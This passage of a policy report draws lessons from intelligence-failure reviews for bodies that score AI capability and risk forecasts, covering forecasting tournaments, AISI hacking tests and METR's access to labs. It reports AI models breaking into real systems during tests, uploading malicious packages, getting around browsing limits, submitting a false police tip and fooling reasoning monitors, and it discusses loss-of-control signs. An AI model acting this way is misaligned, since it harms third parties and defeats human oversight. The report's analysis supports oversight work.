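They found that influential studies usually had some or all of these advantages: sponsorship by the White House or Congress, a war or other studies under way at the same time, good information, and good writing. It also helped if the chairman later became DCI, as Allen Dulles and James Schlesinger did. Studies that recommended more power for the DCI or the Secretary of Defense tended to do best. Studies from inside the intelligence community "uniformly had little effect". The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* suggests that major plans seldom came from inside partly because DCIs had limited authority and the State and Defense Departments had a great deal of influence.

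Fourteen cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose seven of the 14 studies shared a feature that made no difference. The chance that all four successes would have it is 3.5%, but someone who checked 20 such features would have about an even chance of finding at least one that all four successes shared. Warner and McDonald were writing for the DCI's staff, so they were not neutral about studies that gave the DCI more power.

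The Dulles Report is the most informative case because its text stayed the same while its circumstances changed. It had little effect for almost 18 months. Then the Korean War began, and a new DCI, Walter Bedell Smith, used the report to reorganise the CIA. A good report with a powerful sponsor was evidently not enough to bring about change. But the war began only months before Smith took office, so even from this case we can't tell which mattered more.

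### Comparing the designs

The table compares nine reviews by the four levels of learning: a finding, a new rule, a change in practice and a gain in accuracy.

| Review | Independence | Access | Timing | Policymakers' conduct | Publicity | Legal force and follow-up | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity studies, 1955–62 | Agencies graded themselves | Wide | Months after each estimate | Excluded | Secret | None | Finding |
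| Killian's board on Cuba, 1963 | Outsiders advising the President | Wide | Under four months after the discovery | Partly covered | Secret | Advice only | Finding |
| Product Review Division, 1973–75 | The DCI's own staff | Wide | Weeks or months after | Mostly excluded | Secret, then leaked | No charter, but staff pursued some changes | Changed practice |
| Agranat Commission, 1974 | Led by a senior judge | Wide | First report within six months | Ministers' political responsibility excluded | Partly public | Official commission; government created new research units | Changed practice |
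| Team B, 1976 | Outsiders chosen for their views | Same evidence as the CIA | Before the outcome | Excluded | Secret, then leaked | None | Finding, much of it wrong |
| 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Bipartisan panel created by Congress | Wide, with some testimony under oath | Nearly three years after | Covered | Public hearings and a bestselling report | New law within five months; former members graded progress | New rules and some changed practice |
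| Butler review, 2004 | Panel of senior figures | Secret intelligence | 16 months after the invasion | Limited | Public report | Government accepted the conclusions | New rules |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | The President's appointees | Wide, including daily briefs | Two years after the invasion | Excluded | Mostly public | President assigned the work; ODNI reported on itself | New rules |
| Scoring of Canadian forecasts, published 2014 | Government researchers | Forecasts and outcomes | After each outcome | Excluded | Published | None | Accuracy measured, but no gain shown |

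None of these reviews has demonstrably made forecasts more accurate, and only the Canadian researchers measured accuracy systematically. Independence does not explain which reviews changed practice. Killian's board was more independent than the Product Review Division but changed less, probably because the division worked for the man who could order the changes it wanted. That arrangement suited small improvements such as faster warnings but could not have produced a new law.

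Publicity helped the 9/11 Commission but hurt the division, whose post-mortems ended after Congress used them against the agencies. The commission also had a mandate from Congress, good access, a war in progress and an election a few months away. No review in the table had all of these without publicity, so we can't tell how much the publicity added. In *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012), Philip Zelikow, who directed the commission's staff, writes that large organisational change in the United States comes through "evolutions, not revolutions", and he stresses how gradual this change was.

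Policymakers may find a review easier to accept if it doesn't examine their own conduct. President Bush could endorse nearly everything the WMD Commission recommended because the commission had no authority to examine how he had used the intelligence. As a result, nobody learned from that part of the failure. The Chilcot inquiry did examine a prime minister's conduct, but it reported 13 years after the invasion, by which time the people responsible had left office.

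Reforms probably last longer when the law requires them. Marchio argues that many of the measures introduced after 2004 originated in the 1970s, then disappeared until officials had to rediscover them. Congress gave the later review staff a legal duty, and they have lasted much longer than the Product Review Division, which never had a charter. But the cuts of 2025 and 2026 showed that a law cannot guarantee that an office will have enough staff.

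Creating a post also does not guarantee that anyone will do the work. Nolte (2004), in *Preserving Central Intelligence*, recalls that the National Intelligence Council appointed a vice chairman for evaluation in the early 1990s. A decade later, the appointment had produced no rigorous reviews of major intelligence efforts. Nolte, a senior official on the DCI's staff, wanted the agencies to copy the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned and examine successes as well as failures. To keep offices from grading themselves, he proposed drawing reviewers from other offices and having a senior panel sign each major assessment.

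### How accident investigators follow up

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, follows up much more methodically. It sends each recommendation to a named organisation. Staff compare the reply with what the Board asked for, and Board members approve a classification of the reply. The Board tracks every recommendation until closing it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

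In a recent dispute, the Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" in its regulations, so that operators could not use the term to exploit an exemption. The FAA replied that its internal guidance was good enough and it would do nothing more. The Board disagreed, voted to close the recommendation as "unacceptable action", and published both sides' reasons in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Anyone can therefore see what the FAA refused to do and why, which is rarely possible with intelligence reforms.

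In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an apparent success rate of 90% that excludes refusals the Board has not yet closed. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with an unacceptable response. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, reports that the Board had issued more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967 and claimed a success rate of almost 82%.

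Careful tracking shows when a recipient has refused a recommendation, but the NTSB cannot force anyone to comply, and results vary widely between recipients. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on five of 81 recommendations. In July 2026, six months after issuing 50 recommendations on the midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people, the NTSB complained that many of the safety gaps remained.

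Accident investigators also have an easier subject, because similar accidents happen often enough to show whether a fix worked. After a Philadelphia commuter railcar caught fire in February 2025, four more fires followed in the same fleet. Two of them happened after the operator had first tried to reduce the risk, so it was clear within months that the first attempt had not been enough. India's second nuclear test came 24 years after its first, so American intelligence agencies had to wait that long to find out whether they would predict the next one.

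Suppose one kind of accident happens ten times a year and a new rule halves the rate. After two years, investigators would expect ten accidents instead of 20. If the rule had no effect, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be only about 1%. An agency that suffers a disastrous surprise once every 25 years would need 500 years to collect equally strong evidence. The causes of transport accidents also tend not to change in ways that avoid detection. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, investigators found that four bolts were missing, and inspectors can check other jets for the same fault. A foreign government may well hide what it is doing, as India's did in 1998.

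### Does each fix create a new error?

Even a review with every advantage may replace one mistake with another. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He accepted that better procedures could help a little, but saw a drawback in each popular remedy. Planning for the worst is expensive and produces false alarms, which lead readers to ignore warnings. Encouraging rival opinions lets leaders choose the one they already prefer. People soon ignore an official devil's advocate, or else give bad arguments too much weight because it is the advocate's job to make them. Betts also thought that reforms fade as people forget the failure, and that leaders are often more at fault than analysts.

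Some of the record supports the idea that correcting one error can lead to the opposite one. American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Zegart wrote in 2011 that some of the reforms since 2001 had been counterproductive, creating more red tape and fatigue than results. But alternating errors are weak evidence that each correction caused the next mistake. If every error were equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, whatever the previous one had been, about half of all consecutive pairs of errors would still be in opposite directions.

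Reformers can reply that not every improvement involves a trade-off. Suppose five of every 100 crises end in war, and analysts warn of war whenever the signs reach a certain threshold. At first they predict half the wars and raise false alarms in about six of the other 95 crises. After a failure, they might lower the threshold or find better evidence that makes real preparations for war easier to recognise.

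| Per 100 crises | Wars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original practice | 2.5 | About 6 |
| Lower level for sounding the alarm | 0.8 | About 29 |
| Better evidence, same level | 0.8 | About 6 |

Betts distrusted the kind of fix in the middle row. Satellites brought a change closer to the last row in 1961 by showing analysts both where Soviet missiles were and where they were not. The forecasting tournament suggests that training and teamwork can also improve judgement without new secret information. Betts could accept both examples and still expect surprises, since even the last row includes some missed wars.

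Accepting more false alarms can be worthwhile, as it might have been for Israel before October 2023. A reviewer has to count false alarms as well as missed attacks to know whether a reform has improved judgement or only made analysts quicker to warn.

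## How are forecasts of AI capability and risk reviewed now?

Many organisations test AI models and several publish forecasts about them, but no public body appears to be responsible for checking whether past forecasts came true. Research groups do some of this checking, often on their own predictions, and have found errors in both directions. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while a well-known 2025 scenario predicted more progress in its first year than occurred.

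Tests measure what existing AI models can do, whereas forecasts concern models that do not exist yet or harm that has not happened. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the increasingly difficult hacking tests that British government researchers at the AI Security Institute have built since 2023. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, and private companies such as Irregular also test models.

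Testers sometimes make forecasts too. According to gentic.news, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Those rates imply growth of about 2.8 times and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Revising the estimate is useful, but it is different from scoring what the institute had predicted.

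Deciding to release a model also involves a forecast. A company that calls a model safe is predicting how it will behave in untested situations. A later incident can be evidence against that prediction even if every test result was accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest check so far covers a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

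| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four results were not independent. Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models were improving would have missed on all four, so this was closer to one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied odds of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would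 happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

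Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat extending the trend.

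Participants who did well on the 38 short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly. The institute had hoped to use short-term scores to judge whose long-term warnings to trust, but so far the scores do not help with that. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

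The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since recruited a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and surveys them about once a month. Repeated surveys should show how quickly experts change their minds as AI advances, and will produce scores sooner than a tournament whose next results arrive eight years after it began.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026 two of its co-authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18, and the final stage of the scenario,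 from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The grade depends on how the results are averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower figures were more informative, so they are unlikely to have chosen the method to make their forecasts look better. They gave a very low grade to their prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the effect was at the start. A reader could easily mistake that low grade for a sign of slow progress.

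The tournament and the AI Futures Project's scenario are too different to show that forecasters have gone from too cautious to too bold. The tournament's participants answered questions that someone else had set, whereas the AI Futures Project wrote a story about a rapid takeoff, which people who expect slow progress rarely do. The grade also covers only 2025, and at least one leading developer seems to have sped up since.

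Groups have begun to score AI forecasts more regularly, though all of this work is voluntary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to analyse a public survey of forecasts for 2025. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for that year.

### Two checks on AI hacking

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it limited access and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

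In June, Epoch AI used only public evidence to assess Mythos Preview on two skills: finding flaws in software and turning those flaws into working attacks. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into attacks. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because organisations using the model had reported many more flaws than before but had also spent much more on looking for them. Assessing the two skills separately was more useful than calling the model "hype" or a "breakthrough".

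The sceptics' point about GPT-5.5 was weak, because even if a model raised the chance of a major attack to 10% a year, the chance of getting through two months without one would still be about 98%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder test that November. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers tried to make the network secure and did not plant a way to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

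| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%. Real networks may be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards.

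AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. That rating is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer has committed in advance to meet with extra safeguards. The test was a good check on the rating because the rating concerns what a model can do and AISI does not sell the model. How much harm the public version could cause is a separate question that depends heavily on its safeguards. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts risky users.

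Zero Energy makes the improvement look more sudden than other tests do. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "Hard" challenges was 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. A test where results go from no successes to all successes gives little information about how much further a model could go.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. He was candid about this failed forecast by one of the best-informed bodies in the field. But his remark gives no date or probability, so no one can score the forecast or compare it with the institute's other expectations.

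### Anthropic's reviews of its own models

Anthropic has published several reviews of its models' misbehaviour, and in one it corrected an earlier review. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

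Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

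Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. For the September review, researchers reran Mythos 5 from midway points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

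Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but they have since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, a program that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

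When Claude is used to search for Claude's misbehaviour, it may miss the most important cases if it shares the blind spots of the model it is reviewing. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated.

On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data kept behind a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

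Anthropic was slow to notice at least one incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Fortune article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so the delay did little damage this time.

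### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

An outside reviewer has also checked one of Anthropic's claims about its own progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR read that version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The public statement did not show how close the figure was to two.

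METR then made its own assessment from internal records and interviews. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

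In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible. If people did half the work of improving a model 12 times faster, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still cannot check the main conclusion themselves and have to take METR's word for it.

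### What reviewers may see and publish

Reviewers' access grew quickly in 2026. Early in the year, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

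In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six of them now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

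| Review | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Embedded, each within an agreed scope | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins | Transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, and longer if both sides agree |
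| AISI's Zero Energy test | A version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, without cyber safeguards | AISI published a technical report about two weeks after the launch |

Outside review has already led to at least one revision. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, and expected the company to publish a corrected version.

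Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

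Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports addresses part of the complaint, and METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can hire. But the point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove them.

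METR also does a large share of this work. It reviews Anthropic and OpenAI, investigates incidents at both, and says it is a partner of AISI. If its staff share a mistaken assumption, several apparently separate reviews could repeat it.

### International panels and proposals

The International AI Safety Report is one of two broad international reviews of the evidence on AI. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it for a group of governments. They work mainly from published research and have no right to inspect companies. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the 2025 edition treated the danger of AI hacking as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real attacks. The experts had updated their view of the risk, which is different from checking what the 2025 edition had led readers to expect.

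The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel is meant to summarise existing research for governments each year, and it has no inspection powers.

Current proposals mostly concern access and testing. Under a White House accord, companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR has set out what an independent investigator would need to see after a model misbehaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators placed inside the leading companies. He also called for the government to have the power to block risky training. Those laws would produce many more forecasts of risk, but his proposals don't require anyone to score the forecasts afterwards.

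## What does the intelligence record imply for bodies that review AI forecasts?

A body that reviews AI forecasts should track how often they come true, which most intelligence agencies do not routinely do for their own forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to test influential AI forecasts as hard as experts test climate models or intelligence forecasts. That comparison overstates how well intelligence forecasts are tested. The agencies' history is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong with reviews, and it suggests several choices that a new body should make before its first review.

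### Writing the forecast down first

The Rumsfeld Commission issued a warning in 1998 that no one can score: North Korea "could" threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to. A reviewer needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, all recorded before anyone knows the outcome. After comparing the four Cuba reviews, Holland remarked that "not knowing the future imposes a certain degree of honesty". RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* argues to intelligence analysts that probabilities and carefully worded questions fit the standards they already follow.

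Ortega (2025), who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes something close to this for AI in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing an advanced model, developers would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a programmer without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

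The proposal ties each incident to something the company predicted. But the claims don't include probabilities, and a company that writes its own case has a reason to keep them vague. It would be better if reviewers set some of the questions. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could write such cases earlier. Claude's break-ins at real companies happened during tests, so a rule limited to released models might not have covered them.

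Precise questions take time to write, and they may miss what matters. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to general human ability or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. They also want forecasts of how outcomes would change under different policies, because a bare probability does not help an official choose among them. Abbot Smith complained in 1969 that no one can check such forecasts if the government never adopts the policy. A review body may never be able to score some of its most useful forecasts.

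### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Suppose forecasters give each of a series of independent events a 10% chance, but such events really happen 25% of the time. A reviewer wants a test that would wrongly fault accurate forecasters at most 5% of the time and would catch these forecasters 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of resolved forecasts is:

*n* = [(1.645√(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842√(0.25 × 0.75)) / 0.15]² ≈ 33

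The square roots measure how much a single outcome varies if the true rate is 10% or 25%. The multipliers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.15 is the gap between the two rates. For a sample this small, the approximation slightly underestimates the number of forecasts needed. An exact calculation gives 40, and the reviewer rejects the 10% figure if eight or more of the events happen.

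The American review staff of the 1970s issued seven post-mortems in 21 months, or four a year. If four comparable forecasts came due each year, a review body would need ten years to collect 40. The first and last would hardly be comparable, because AI changes so much in ten years. At the end of 2016, nobody had built a modern large language model. A single year's results are very weak evidence. If forecasters give each of four events a 10% chance and are right, there is about a 66% chance that none will happen. If the true chance is 25%, there is still about a 32% chance that none will.

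Large errors show up sooner than small ones. If events given a 10% chance happened half the time, eight forecasts would be enough to reveal the error. But telling 10% from 15% takes about 250 forecasts, and telling 1% from 2.5% takes about 390. At four forecasts a year, 390 would take nearly a century. No one can check forecasts of catastrophe this way, or would want to, since the data would probably include real catastrophes.

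Reviewers can ask more questions, but related questions add less information than unrelated ones. If the 40 forecasts came in groups of ten, each about one technology, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of only 0.1, the reviewer would need 40 × (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 76, forecasts to get as much information as 40 unrelated ones would give.

### Signs short of a catastrophe

Reviewers can instead score forecasts of the steps that would have to come before a disaster. Suppose a serious accident requires a model to attempt something forbidden, the safeguards to fail and the staff not to notice for a week. If a company estimates each step at 10% and the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If the true figure for each is 25%, the chance is about 1.6%, roughly 16 times as high. Tests and near misses can reveal the error in each estimate before all three steps have ever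 happened together. But the steps may not be independent. A model that hides what it is doing makes both the safeguards and the staff more likely to fail at the same time, so the true risk could be higher still.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts an intelligence method called indications and warning, in which analysts list in advance the signs that should precede an attack and then watch for them. The institute lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. It grades the situation from level 0, with no signs, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. A scale agreed in advance might have helped the CIA analysts of 1973 who kept waiting for one more sign before raising the alarm.

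However, the levels have no probabilities attached. The institute reports that all seven signs have already appeared in real use, which puts them at level 2 or higher by its own definitions. Reviewers could score the scheme if the institute estimated the chance of reaching level 3 within a year.

An indicator is worth scoring only if it is connected to the disaster. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term. A forecaster with a good record on near misses may still be wrong about catastrophes.

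### Successes and false alarms

The 1970s staff almost never reviewed successes. Shryock later recommended giving them more attention, because they are at least as easy to learn from as mistakes. An AI review body should study a random sample of forecasts as well as the failures that make the news. Most of the sample will concern things that went as expected, so the work will be dull, and it will leave less time to investigate the disasters that legislators want explained.

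False alarms are harder to judge because a warning can prevent the event it predicts, as with the Alert Memoranda of the 1970s. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that if an agency had held usable information about the attacks of 11 September, the attacks would not have happened. AI companies face the same difficulty when they hold back a model they consider dangerous and no harm follows. Reviewers can record how people responded to the warning and check whether the danger was real, for instance by testing whether the model can break into a well-defended network.

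In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, calls for officials to piece near misses together before a disaster. She describes how OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. Easterly compares such incidents to the warnings before 11 September and proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the latest signals is and send a classified assessment to one senior White House official.

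That could mean 52 alarming stories a year, the kind of worst-case warning that Kent distrusted. Easterly's plan doesn't include a later check on which stories proved right. The council could add one with little effort by giving each story a probability and reviewing it a year later.

### Access without control

The senators who reviewed the Iraq estimate in 2004 missed part of the problem because they never saw the president's daily briefs. Reviewers of AI forecasts depend just as heavily on what companies show them. According to Sarma and colleagues, companies' own records, such as logs of changes to their code, are the best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Interviews are a poor substitute. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

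Ortega would give a government agency the legal power to test a model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and obtain documents. No British agency has similar powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that if a company refuses to let the AI Security Institute test a model before release, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. Requiring the institute to announce refusals would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets.

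Wider access makes leaks more likely. After 2001, American agencies shared more documents across a common network so that they would not miss connections again. In 2010 an army private copied thousands of them for WikiLeaks, an example Tetlock and Mellers use to show that each fix has drawbacks. A company could reasonably worry that its methods would be easiest to steal from a reviewer's laptop. That risk is a good reason to have few reviewers and secure rooms, but it does not justify letting the company decide what the reviewers conclude. If the company wants to remove a passage, an outsider cleared to read it could check whether it is dangerous or merely embarrassing.

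Funding can also give the funder control. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Yet models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report, with humans directing and checking the work, so complete independence may already be hard to find.

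### Judging the people who decide

The WMD Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the Iraq intelligence. An AI review with the same limit would assess whether the testers were right, but not whether executives or ministers listened to them. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that American agencies correctly forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but that the policy response was too weak given how clear the warning was. A review of the forecast alone would have recorded a success without examining the response.

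An AI developer could make later review possible by recording, before each release, the probability of serious harm it has accepted and who accepted it. A board that can judge chief executives will probably get less help from them than the WMD Commission got from President Bush. Witnesses may also say less if courts can use their testimony.

Aviation handles this by separating investigation from blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to do the same in the European Union's rules on reporting AI incidents, with independent investigators and reporting kept separate from liability. It warns that if the same organisations operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

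But people harmed by an AI system may deserve compensation, and a company should not gain immunity just by reporting first. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims prove their case with other evidence.

### Deciding in advance what to publish

Shryock's staff wrote for insiders, and unplanned exposure helped end the reviews. A new body cannot avoid criticism, but it can avoid that kind of surprise by deciding in advance what it will publish and when. It might release every score and recommendation on a fixed date and withhold only details that would help an attacker. StateScoop reports on a Utah proposal with a similar aim, under which companies in the state's "sandbox", a supervised scheme for trying out AI products, would pledge in advance to publish the findings of investigations.

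Publishing forecasts leads to some loss of candour, because forecasters who know that everyone will see their numbers may choose ones that look safe. But secrecy would leave outsiders knowing very little. After the Hugging Face break-in, CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, warned that policymakers and the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg". A promise of secrecy is also unreliable, because a legislature can demand the documents, as Congress did in 1975.

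### Following up recommendations

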